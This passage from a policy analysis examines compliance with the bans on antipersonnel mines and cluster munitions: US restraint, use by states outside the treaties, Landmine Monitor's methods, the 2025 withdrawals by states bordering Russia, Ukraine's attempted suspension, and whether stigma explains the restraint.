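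The public may have learned of the plan only by accident. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that sellers often split sensitive deals into batches small enough to avoid notifying Congress, and that Turkish officials had failed to split this one through incompetence. Sellers who do this clearly want to avoid attention, but Turkey had an obvious reason besides stigma, since Russia demanded that it stop the transfer.

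### Allegations from Iran

During the 2026 war with Iran, campaigners heard allegations that the United States, Israel or both had used cluster munitions there. The Monitor could not verify the allegations and did not list the United States as a confirmed user for the period. The mines found near Shiraz apparently came from an air-dropped dispenser that works like a cluster bomb, but they do not settle the matter because the convention does not cover mines.

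A confirmed case would be the first known American use in more than 16 years. The lack of confirmation so far is only moderately reassuring, because outside investigators have had little access to Iran. In Yemen, photographs of the submunitions took about six months to become public, and the American government has still not acknowledged them.

### Weaker restraint than for mines

The United States has held back less from cluster munitions than from antipersonnel mines. It used cluster munitions on a large scale until 2003, twelve years after its last large-scale use of mines. It first sent them to Ukraine sixteen months before it first sent mines, and it sent them more often. It has also signed a contract for new cluster munitions, while there is no public evidence that it has bought new antipersonnel mines since the 1990s. Only its record of use since 2009 looks similar for the two weapons,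 and the allegations from Iran leave that in some doubt.

One reason is that American presidents promised less on cluster munitions than on landmines. Clinton set a date for joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and Obama and Biden accepted most of its rules outside Korea, but no president set a date for joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The 2008 policy committed the Pentagon to a more reliable weapon, so critics could use that promise to object to failure rates but not to the weapon itself. The XM1208 directly addresses the objection to failure rates.

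Cluster shells are also easier to bring back into use. An army can fire them from howitzers it already has, with crews who know how to use them. Unlike American mines, they don't depend on batteries. The shells become less reliable with age, but they still work well enough for a government that needs ammunition quickly. Giving them away can also cost less than destroying them.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions probably also puts less pressure on the United States than the Mine Ban Treaty does. It has 50 fewer parties, and Poland, Romania, Greece and Turkey, NATO allies whose armies matter to American planners, never joined. Article 21 gives the allies that did join clearer permission to operate alongside American forces.

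Military usefulness may matter more than any of this. Since 2015 the Army has replaced the M26 rocket's submunitions with a warhead that spreads 160,000 tungsten fragments. It found no comparable substitute for its cluster howitzer shells, which were the first cluster munitions the United States sent to Ukraine. The cluster munition it ordered from Israel is also a howitzer shell.

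## What did other outsiders do?

Besides the United States, 34 states are outside the Mine Ban Treaty. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor lists only four of them as having recently laid antipersonnel mines: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. The list was several times longer in the late 1990s but had only one name in 2021. Outsiders have shown less restraint with cluster munitions.

### How the Monitor decides who used a weapon

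The International Campaign to Ban Landmines created the Monitor in June 1998. Members of both treaties now rely on it instead of an inspectorate, though it has no right to inspect. More than a dozen researchers collect public information, each covering one or more countries. The Monitor does not send them into war zones. A committee from five campaign and aid groups reviews their work.

It therefore depends on evidence from other people. In Ukraine, researchers used photographs and factory markings to identify at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russia has used since February 2022, some made as recently as 2021, according to the 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor. The evidence against Ukraine comes largely from its own soldiers, who posted images of their mines on social media. The posts show that Ukrainian troops used mines but not how many.

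A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, shows how the Monitor treats a contested case. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying mines that had injured Thai soldiers on patrol near the border. It asked for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty allows. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on Cambodian territory. A British mine expert who examined pictures of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. In 2025 the Monitor still recorded this only as an allegation. A year later it reported evidence of new mine use in the border area but did not say who was responsible.

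The Monitor's researchers belong to the campaign whose treaty they assess. They have reason to present the ban both as a success and as under threat, since each helps to raise money and attention. Several governments fund the work, including the United States, although its money may not go towards research on who uses mines. The best protection against bias is that the Monitor cites its evidence and separates unproven claims from confirmed ones. Its list of users is therefore a minimum, and it probably misses some use in places that journalists cannot reach.

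### Governments that laid mines

| Period or edition of Landmine Monitor | Governments confirmed as users | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | – | 17 |
| 2005 | Myanmar, Nepal, Russia | 3 |
| 2010 | Myanmar | 1 |
| 2011 | Israel, Libya, Myanmar | 3 |
| 2019 | Myanmar | 1 |
| 2021 | Myanmar | 1 |
| 2022 | Myanmar, Russia | 2 |
| 2023 | Myanmar, Russia, Ukraine | 3 |
| 2025 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | 5 |
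| 2026 | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | 5 |

Most of the fall came within a few years of the treaty. When the count rose again in 2011, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2011) called new use "the exception and not the norm", which remained true for the next decade. Syria joined Myanmar on the list of users for several years during its civil war. Human Rights Watch noted in its *Statement on New Use of Anti-Personnel Mines, Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* that neither used large numbers of mines.

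Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended that period. The Monitor describes the result as the most widespread use of antipersonnel mines in decades. Counting the governments that use mines doesn't show this scale, because Russia counts as one user and so does North Korea, which laid mines at points along its own borders with South Korea and China. The campaign learned of North Korea's mines partly from the South Korean authorities, who are not neutral. Iran's Revolutionary Guards laid mines along Iran's borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan.

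Better evidence may explain part of the recent rise. Soldiers now carry phones and post what they see, whereas in 2005 a government could lay a few hundred mines on a remote border and expect nobody to notice. This could account for one or two of the new names, but not Russia, whose mines would have been obvious in any decade.

*Landmine Monitor 2019*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reported that most of the 33 states then outside the treaty followed its key provisions anyway. This is fair on use and trade but too generous on stockpiles, which the treaty also bans. The Monitor's estimates from those years put Russia's stockpile at 26.5 million antipersonnel mines, Pakistan's at about 6 million, India's at 4 to 5 million and China's at just under 5 million.

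### Makers and sellers

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. By 2005, Landmine Monitor had cut its list of producers to 13, removing Egypt and Iraq that year (DefenceTalk, *Use of Antipersonnel Mines Declined in 2005*, 2005). Twenty years later, it still listed 12.

However, only four of the twelve countries on the list (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be making or developing mines in 2025. The other eight (Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam) are listed because they have not promised never to do so. A country that makes no mines can therefore stay on the list for decades, then leave it by making that promise, without closing any factories.

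The trade shrank even more. The 2005 report found almost no trade in antipersonnel mines anywhere. On 20 November 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) still described a "virtual end to transfers", but the United States announced its first shipment of the mines to Ukraine the same day. Iran had been advertising antipersonnel mines for export, although the Monitor reported no buyer.

Several outsiders, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea, restricted mine exports in the 1990s. They gave up little by doing so, because the foreign market was collapsing as buyers joined the treaty, and they could still keep and use their own mines.

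### What governments said at the UN

Every year since 1997 the UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty. The first passed by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. In 2024 the result was 173 to one, with 14 abstentions. The treaty then had 164 parties, so at least nine states that had not joined it voted for the resolution.

More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution for several years and then joined the treaty, although two of them, Estonia and Finland, have since left. Singapore has also voted in favour but has moved no closer to joining. It told the UN in 2024 that it supports all initiatives against the "indiscriminate use" of mines, but that a blanket ban may be counterproductive because states have a right to arm themselves.

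Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea abstained in 2024 for much the same stated reason, that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had security needs that kept them from joining. Egypt and Iran also objected that governments had negotiated the treaty outside the UN. None of the six defended the harm that mines do to civilians. But a state can endorse an aim without acting on it, so their commitment has to be judged by their conduct.

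**China** comes closest to speaking like a member. It praises the treaty's humanitarian purpose, has voted for the resolution since 2005 and has sent observers to members' meetings. It is not known to be making antipersonnel mines now, and the Monitor does not list it as a recent user, which is fairly consistent with its words. But the limits it has accepted are those of Amended Protocol II. It promised in 1996 not to export mines that break the protocol's rules, which leaves it free to sell mines that meet those rules but are forbidden by the Mine Ban Treaty. It has also kept millions of mines, citing its long land borders as a reason.

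**India and Pakistan** both say they want a world without antipersonnel mines, but both laid large numbers of them after the treaty took effect. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two armies mobilised along the border. Over the following months India laid an estimated two million mines, and Pakistan also laid many. The mines killed and injured farmers and many of the Indian soldiers who handled them. The Monitor's recent editions list neither government as a user, but the two countries have not had another mobilisation as long. India is still one of the four apparently active producers, while Pakistan is not known to be making mines.

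**South Korea** depends on mines more openly than any other democracy outside the treaty. It accepts the humanitarian argument in principle and stopped exports in the 1990s, but it keeps minefields along the border with the North and appears to be making or developing new mines. Its conduct is fairly consistent with its stated position, because it has always claimed an exception for its own defence.

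**Myanmar** has changed least. Its armed forces have laid antipersonnel mines every year since the first Landmine Monitor appeared in 1999, and they used more in 2024 and 2025 as the civil war spread. A deputy defence minister told parliament in 2016 that the army was still using them, which few governments admit. Myanmar neither opposed the UN resolution nor abstained in 2024, but its UN ambassador represented the government that the army had overthrown in 2021, so its position there is not evidence of the army's views.

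**Russia** for many years spoke like the other abstainers, describing a world without mines as a long-term goal. In October 1997 President Boris Yeltsin even said that Russia would sign the treaty. Meanwhile, the army laid mines in Chechnya, and Russia was still on the Monitor's list of users in 2005. It was off the list by 2010, after the fighting in Chechnya had died down.

By December 2022, ten months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia had already used mines extensively, but it still did not vote against the resolution that month. In 2023 it cast the first vote against the resolution in 26 years, and in 2024 it was again the only opponent. The change brought Russia's votes into line with its conduct. Its earlier abstentions had not visibly restrained its army, which began laying mines while Russia was still abstaining.

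Investigators have to see how soldiers set up the MOB, a Russian mine used in Ukraine, before they can classify it. A soldier can fire it by remote control, which the treaty would allow even a member to do. If it is fitted with a tripwire or a sensor that responds to footsteps, it is an antipersonnel mine.

### Cluster munitions

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have complied with it almost completely. Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that there had been no confirmed use by a party since governments adopted the text in May 2008. Mines Action Canada (2026) adds that no party is known to have made or transferred the weapons since joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

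Five governments outside the convention used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran fired them into Israel repeatedly in 2026. Someone also used them in northern Mali in May 2026, but the Monitor could not establish who. Mali is a party to the convention, so if its own forces were responsible, this would be the first known use by a party.

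Besides the unverified allegations of American or Israeli use in Iran, Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) lists unverified allegations of use by Pakistan in Afghanistan, by Israel in Lebanon and by Houthi forces in Israel. If even half of these are true, the number of users is well above five.

The most revealing case is Thailand, which belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty but not to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. During their 2025 border conflict, Thailand invoked the mine ban to press Cambodia to answer for antipersonnel mines, but also used cluster munitions against Cambodia. Its disapproval of mines evidently did not extend to cluster munitions, which harm civilians in a similar way.

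In 2026 the Monitor found evidence of new production in half of the 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. China has shown restraint with mines but still makes cluster munitions, although it has not been named as a recent user of them. Ukraine was added to the list of 18 only recently, after researchers re-examined evidence that it had tested a rocket with a cluster warhead in 2019.

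North Korea tested ballistic missiles with cluster warheads twice in April 2026. It has also supplied cluster munitions to Russia, which used them in Ukraine in 2025, though it is unclear when they were delivered. Press reports described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, a party to the convention, but the Monitor could not confirm that any arrived.

### The casualties

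Cluster munitions are known to have killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, and 927 of them, nearly nine-tenths, were casualties of the war in Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion attributes 902 of the casualties in Ukraine to attacks and 25 to remnants, and calls the worldwide total the second highest since the Monitor began recording. The Monitor recorded casualties from attacks in only one other country, Myanmar, where the number, by subtraction, was 44.

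The pattern is different for mines and explosive remnants, which caused 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891, the most of any country for the third year running. Myanmar and Syria together accounted for half the world total. The Associated Press report on ABC News put the toll in Myanmar at about five people a day and found some contamination in almost two-thirds of its townships.

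Ukraine recorded only 293 such casualties in 2024, despite the heaviest mine-laying in decades. This is probably because civilians have left the front line and armies do not publish their losses. If so, many of the casualties from these mines will come later, when people go home, as has happened in Syria. Casualty figures are therefore a poor guide to how many mines governments are laying now.

The casualty figures are also less certain than they look. In June, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. By November, as more reports came in, the figure had grown to two and a half times that, while Syria's had not changed. A 10% rise from one year to the next could partly reflect better reporting. A longer trend is more convincing. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many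 as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

Improvised mines did even more damage, with 2,077 casualties in 2024. Armed groups make most of these, from fertiliser, scrap metal and simple pressure switches. The treaty bans improvised mines too, though news reports usually call them improvised explosive devices, or IEDs.

### Armed groups

Rebels and militias cannot join a treaty, because only states can. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must punish anyone who uses antipersonnel mines on their territory, but this does little to deter a group already at war with the government. In 2025 the Monitor reported mine use by armed groups in 13 countries, ten of them parties to the treaty. Nine of the 13 are in or near the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where researchers could rarely check what happened. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2023) counted at least five countries, but the limited reporting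 from the Sahel makes the two totals hard to compare.

Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers these groups a substitute for a treaty. A group that signs its Deed of Commitment agrees to a total ban on antipersonnel mines, including improvised ones, and to cooperate in clearing them. The group's leaders usually sign in Geneva, in the room where governments agreed the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the cantonal government keeps the document. The deed includes a clause that it does not change a group's legal status, which is meant to reassure governments that signing does not amount to recognition.

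More than 50 groups had signed by the early 2020s. They promise to report on what they have done, to answer questions and to let Geneva Call inspect areas that may contain mines. Geneva Call also gathers information from local organisations, journalists and the Monitor. If it suspects a breach, it can send a mission, as it did to the Philippines in 2009 to examine accusations against the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. Its only sanction is to publish what it finds. A government can also refuse inspectors access to rebel territory.

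The clearest results come from groups that wanted to be treated as governments. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed a pledge not to use antipersonnel mines in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed the pledge in 2001, while it was fighting the Sudanese state. This removed one of Sudan's reasons for staying outside the mine ban treaty, and Sudan ratified it in 2003. When South Sudan became independent in 2011 under the movement's government, it joined the treaty too.

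The evidence is harder to interpret in other cases. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed the deed in 2006, but Turkey kept accusing it of laying mines. The PKK answered that it used only charges detonated by remote control, which the deed permits. After an explosion, it can be very difficult to tell which kind of device went off.

The groups that sign were probably already the most willing to give up mines, so not all of their good conduct can be credited to the deed. The largest users of recent years, such as Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, never signed. A public promise is also not enough by itself. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, condemned antipersonnel mines as un-Islamic in 1998, but a decade later his fighters were planting improvised mines across southern Afghanistan that anyone could set off by stepping on them.

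## Why have members left since 2025?

All five countries that have left either treaty border Russia, and all cited the threat from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lithuania left both treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left only the Mine Ban Treaty, because they had never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Six exits in under a year

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to ReliefWeb's *Lithuania's departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition*. Its membership ended on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons, according to the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026).

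Later that month, ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to back an exit, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Lithuania's followed in May.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
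|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal on the same day. Acting together probably made leaving easier, because each government could point to the others and critics could not single one out.

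### No exit during a war

The rules for leaving are the same in both treaties. A state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the UN Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The exit takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a party until the conflict is over.

The clause on armed conflict is meant to keep governments from dropping the ban when they most want the weapon. If Poland had been at war on 20 February 2026, it would have remained bound by the treaty until the war ended, even though it had given notice in peacetime.

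The clause also means that a government expecting an invasion must give notice at least six months before the fighting starts if it wants to leave in time. This gave the states on Russia's border a reason to leave in 2025, while they were still at peace.

### The governments' military case

In their joint statement of March 2025, the Baltic and Polish ministers argued that the threat to NATO's eastern members had grown sharply and that their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons. Officials in Finland and Lithuania gave the same reason for planning to make mines, according to Reuters' *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*.

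In 2020 the Pentagon argued that mines help soldiers who face a much larger enemy. That argument is stronger for these countries, because they have their own territory to defend. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 km long, while the Baltic states are small and could lose much of their territory before allied reinforcements arrived.

Lithuania made a similar argument for cluster munitions. It feared that Russia might attack it next if Russia won in Ukraine, and believed the weapons would strengthen deterrence and help against targets spread over a wide area, according to Chronicle India's *Lithuania Exits the Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

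The ministers also meant their decision as a warning to Russia that they would use every necessary means of defence. A government that wants to deter an enemy has reason to announce that it may use a weapon. Exposing a policy, one of the campaigners' main tools, is much less useful against a government that has already announced it.

### The replies

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said Lithuania's exit from the cluster munition ban weakened vital protections for civilians. ReliefWeb carried the related argument that Lithuania might increase the danger to its own people. A country that fights an invader on its own soil leaves duds and mines among its own citizens after the war.

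Laos shows how long that can last. American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions on the country between 1964 and 1973, and an estimated 80 million failed to explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). The national clearance agency has dealt with about 2.08 million explosive items since 1996. Even if all of these were submunitions, they would make up less than 3% of the estimated duds. No Baltic army would use cluster munitions on anything like this scale, so Laos is a better guide to how long clearance takes than to how much Lithuania would have to clear.

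Mark Hiznay, the Monitor's ban policy editor, made the same point about mines in Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* of the ban. He said five states had given up their obligations "in a matter of months", while clearing mined land and helping new victims can take decades.

These replies are right about the harm, but a government that thinks it may lose its independence could accept every casualty figure and still prefer mines to occupation. A more direct reply is that the Mine Ban Treaty already allows anti-vehicle mines and charges that a watching soldier fires, so the countries that left gained only the extra military value of mines that their victims set off. That value is hard to estimate, especially now that drones can do some of the same work.

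Norway is now the only NATO member bordering Russia that still belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, and it said that it regretted Finland's decision to leave. A border with Russia was therefore not enough by itself to make a member leave. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 km long and lies in the Arctic, so Norway may have less need of mines. It also led the campaign against cluster munitions and has more of a humanitarian reputation to protect.

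### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Unlike the neighbours that left, Ukraine was already at war, so under the clause on armed conflict its withdrawal would have taken effect only after the fighting ended. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law on withdrawal on 15 July 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026). On 21 July, Ukraine announced that it would instead suspend its obligations until the end of the war, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported.

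Ukraine argued that a state fighting an international armed conflict may suspend certain treaty obligations (UN News, 2025). Its foreign ministry also said that Russia's mass use of antipersonnel mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow a suspension. It contains no provision for one, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines. It also bars reservations, which would let a state join while exempting itself from parts of the treaty. If a government at war could suspend the treaty, the rule against leaving during a war would have no purpose.

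General treaty law gives Ukraine a little more support for suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. A state may sometimes suspend a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined, and Ukraine ratified this one in 2005, nine years before Russia first attacked. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they clearly foresaw war, because the treaty includes a rule about leaving during one. A state can also sometimes suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach by another party, but Russia never joined this one and so cannot have breached it.

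Under the strict reading, Ukraine must fight without a weapon that its enemy uses freely, and it cannot leave the treaty until the war is over. Supporters of the treaty answer that the ban protects civilians, who need protection most during a war. If each member could stop obeying once it was attacked, the ban would restrain governments mainly when they had little use for mines.

Ukraine had begun to depart from the treaty before it announced the suspension. It received American antipersonnel mines in late 2024, about eight months before the announcement. Human Rights Watch also reported growing signs of new Ukrainian mine use, and public information suggesting that Ukraine was making mines, some of them for drones to lay. The suspension therefore looks more like a legal defence of existing conduct than the start of a new policy.

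### What did leaving cost?

Lithuania's exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions drew condemnation from at least 47 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty seem to have drawn fewer formal objections. By December 2025, at least 22 of the treaty's parties had expressed deep concern, as had the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates. At least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition asking the five governments to stay. The counts of 47 and 22 countries may cover different kinds of statement, but there is no sign that criticism grew as more states left.

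The Mine Ban Treaty's members responded to the withdrawals at their annual meeting in Geneva on 1–5 December 2025, when all five governments had given notice but none had yet left. Abramson reported that some delegations acknowledged the departing governments' security concerns, while others rejected any military justification for mines. In the final report, members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

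The members were firmer about Ukraine, which did not attend. They rejected its legal position, stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", and called on Ukraine to engage further with them, but they announced no penalty. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, had urged governments that week to speak out and prevent further departures, according to Common Dreams. No other state has left since, although it is impossible to know whether the criticism contributed to that.

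Leaving carried little political risk at home because few legislators opposed it. Latvia's parliament voted 66 to 14 to leave, Finland's 157 to 18, and Poland's lower house 413 to 15. Campaigners in the 1990s had made a ban popular in many countries, but in these three, fear of Russia now mattered more to almost every party.

Within NATO, the exits have created a practical problem mainly for the allies that stayed in the treaty. Canada leads the NATO force in Latvia, Britain leads the one in Estonia, and Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania. All three still belong to the Mine Ban Treaty and may not assist anyone with antipersonnel mines. A Canadian engineer could not help Latvian soldiers lay them, and a joint commander would have to keep Canadian troops out of any mine-laying in a defence plan. None of the three appears to have reduced its forces because of the exits. Canada still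 calls the treaty "a core priority", Global Rift reported, but it also has a strong interest in defending Latvia.

Investors have had less to react to, because a fund can only exclude manufacturers it can identify. If private European companies win contracts to make the new mines, they may face the same choice Elbit faced over its cluster shell.

So far, leaving has led mostly to criticism and some extra work for allied planners, both of which the governments had probably expected. It may still do serious harm later, if the new mines have to be cleared or if other countries also leave, but much of that harm would fall on other people.

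### Plans for new mines

Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to make antipersonnel mines after leaving the treaty. Lithuania planned to start production with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Officials told Reuters that the two countries wanted to supply Ukraine as well as themselves. Once outside the treaty, they could make and supply the mines without breaking it, but Ukraine would break it by accepting them.

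Finland plans to acquire one million landmines. Overton (2026) objected to the plan on behalf of the British group Action on Armed Violence, in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015 to comply with the treaty, so the purchase would roughly restore its old stockpile. Spread evenly along the Russian border, a million mines would be about 750 per kilometre, although an army would concentrate them where it expected an attack.

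In late November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of antipersonnel mines between them. This was still only a plan nine months after Poland became the last of the five states to leave the treaty. The five are no longer bound by its ban on laying mines, but they do not seem to have laid any yet. The 2026 Landmine Monitor reportedly did not list any of them among the governments that had newly used mines.

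Finnish officials have said they would use mines only in defensive operations, according to UNITED24 Media. This promise rules out very little, since hardly any government would describe its own minefields as offensive. The Baltic and Polish ministers also promised to keep obeying the laws of war, including those that protect civilians. Estonia went further in March 2025, when its defence minister said it had no plans to develop, stockpile or use antipersonnel mines. Estonia seems to have left partly out of solidarity with its neighbours and partly to be free to acquire mines later.

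There is less sign of activity on cluster munitions. Lithuania is not among the 18 states that make them or reserve the right to, but it could still buy them abroad.

### The conference in Vientiane

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) met in Vientiane, Laos, on 14–18 September 2026 for their third review conference, the first since Lithuania left. The draft declaration that the Lao presidency circulated in July, *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), would have had members "deeply regret" the exit and work to prevent others. It warned that the exit could set a precedent.

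But the draft also described Lithuania as "exercising its national sovereignty" under the withdrawal article. That wording recognises Lithuania's legal right to leave, and is milder than the draft's condemnation of any use of cluster munitions "by any actor, under any circumstances". The presidency may have wanted to stay on friendly terms with Lithuania, since the draft review document encourages it to rejoin. The drawback is that other governments considering withdrawal could see that members would treat it as regrettable but legitimate.

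CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the conference ended with agreement on a five-year action plan. The plan covers practical work such as surveying and clearing land and teaching people about the danger, and it gives environmental damage more attention than the previous plan did. Delegates also heard allegations of new use. The campaign reported that Thailand had admitted using cluster munitions and that Mali faced calls to investigate the attack on its territory.

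The convention has gained only two members on net since its previous review conference ended in 2021. Nigeria and South Sudan joined in 2023 and Vanuatu in 2025, while Lithuania left. Support at the UN has been less steady. Between 144 and 148 states voted for the annual resolution in 2021–2023, but only 121 did in December 2024, three months after Lithuania gave notice. The number rose to 138 a year later, after Lithuania had left, so its exit did not start a lasting decline.

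## Was stigma the cause of the restraint?

The campaign against mines has always claimed that stigma caused the restraint. *Treaty in Detail*, a guide from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), states that most countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty "are responding to international pressure" and have stopped using, producing and transferring mines. Most of these countries did behave roughly this way until 2022, but pressure may not have been the cause, because a government can stop using a weapon for other reasons.

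Stigma caused the restraint only if some governments outside the treaty would have used, made or sold the weapon had they not expected disapproval. A government that never wanted the weapon is not an example of this, even if it praises the ban. The effect can also be indirect. If disapproval stopped an army from buying mines in 2000, and the army therefore had none to use in 2015, stigma caused the later restraint too.

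Bower, who thinks the norm matters, concedes in *Authority in the Breach* that nobody can infer a government's reasons from its behaviour alone. To choose between stigma and other explanations, we would have to ask what else would be true if each were correct.

### Had the weapons lost their value?

Russia and Ukraine both returned to mines in a major war, and Ukraine broke a treaty to do it. This suggests that armies did not, in general, give up mines because they had become useless. That explanation is only slightly stronger for cluster munitions, since the United States has ordered a new type.

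The military value of mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine is disputed. *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, called antipersonnel mines "crucial offensive and defensive tools" in the war. *Withdrawal symptoms*, an article defending the bans, objects that the only source for this was a paper by Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, which explained how minefields had held back offensives but never mentioned antipersonnel mines. The article also found that an estimate of 300,000 casualties from Ukrainian cluster munitions rested on private remarks by unnamed American military professionals.

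These are good objections to the claim that the weapons are effective. They matter less for explaining the restraint, because commanders act on what they believe a mine will do, and commanders on both sides have believed in mines enough to lay huge numbers of them.

Mines may have been of little use in the particular wars the United States fought after 1991. American forces were usually attacking or hunting insurgents, while a minefield mainly helps a defender hold ground. Nothing in the American record of use rules out this narrower explanation.

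### Did armies have something better?

Restraint that depends on substitutes should end when the substitutes run out. Something close to this happened with American cluster shells, when a long period of restraint on transfers ended because ordinary shells were scarce. *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (Lewis and Sagoo, 2023) noted that the United States meant to supply cluster shells only until it could make more ammunition of other types.

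This explanation fits mines less well. *Withdrawal symptoms* argues that drones, precision weapons and constant surveillance have largely taken over the role of mines, but in Ukraine drones seem to add to minefields more than they replace them. Both armies there use drones heavily, and the country has still seen the heaviest mine-laying in decades.

Substitutes are also not a fully separate explanation, since objections to mines gave the United States a reason to pay for research into alternatives.

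### Were there too few suitable wars?

Bower's reply to this objection is that the world did not become peaceful enough to explain the change. He cites a count of 32 armed conflicts involving states in 2007, a year when only Myanmar and Russia regularly laid mines. Between 1997 and 1999, 17 governments had used them, and 16 of those were outside the treaty at the time. (The exception was Senegal.)

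The comparison is weaker than it looks because most states had joined the treaty by 2007, so many of the governments fighting that year were legally bound. A better test is how states outside the treaty behaved when they fought a ground war at home or prepared for one. Russia laid mines in Chechnya, India and Pakistan laid them along their border in 2001–02, and the governments of Nepal, Libya, Syria and Myanmar laid them during internal conflicts. This list leaves out outsiders that fought without using mines, so it cannot show how often stigma restrained them. But there are enough cases to suggest that many outsiders left mines in storage mainly because they had no pressing use for them.

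American conduct does not show whether stigma caused the restraint, because even in wars as large as the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces did not have to stop a stronger army from advancing.

### Did the American limits come too early?

American forces largely stopped using mines after 1991, Congress stopped exports of them in 1992, and American use of cluster munitions had fallen sharply by 2003. Each change came before the treaty banning that weapon, so the treaties cannot have caused the changes.

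However, the stigma began before the treaties. The international campaign against mines was about four years old when the United States gave the president sole authority over their use in 1996, and it was at its height when American production ended. The timing is strong evidence against stigma as the cause of the changes in 1991 and 1992, but much weaker evidence against it as a cause of the later ones.

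Bush and Obama both added new limits after 1997, which they would have had little reason to do if earlier causes explained everything. The government also went on buying no new antipersonnel mines. Stigma explains these decisions better than it explains the original gap in use.

### Did states join because they had already stopped?

This objection is about members, but it also matters for outsiders, because campaigners cite the number of members as proof of the norm's strength. If most members gave up nothing by joining, a long list of them should impress outsiders less.

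Threatened states seem to have avoided joining. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) applied survival analysis, which models how long each state took to ratify, to the two bans and the 1980 convention. Democracies joined sooner, as did states in regions where most others had ratified, while an insecure environment delayed or prevented ratification.

But many members did give up weapons. Ninety-four parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, more than half the membership, have destroyed stockpiles. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions* describes governments that had meant to ban only old, unreliable types. Rhetorical entrapment led them to ratify a treaty that banned all the cluster munitions they had, including some they had just bought.

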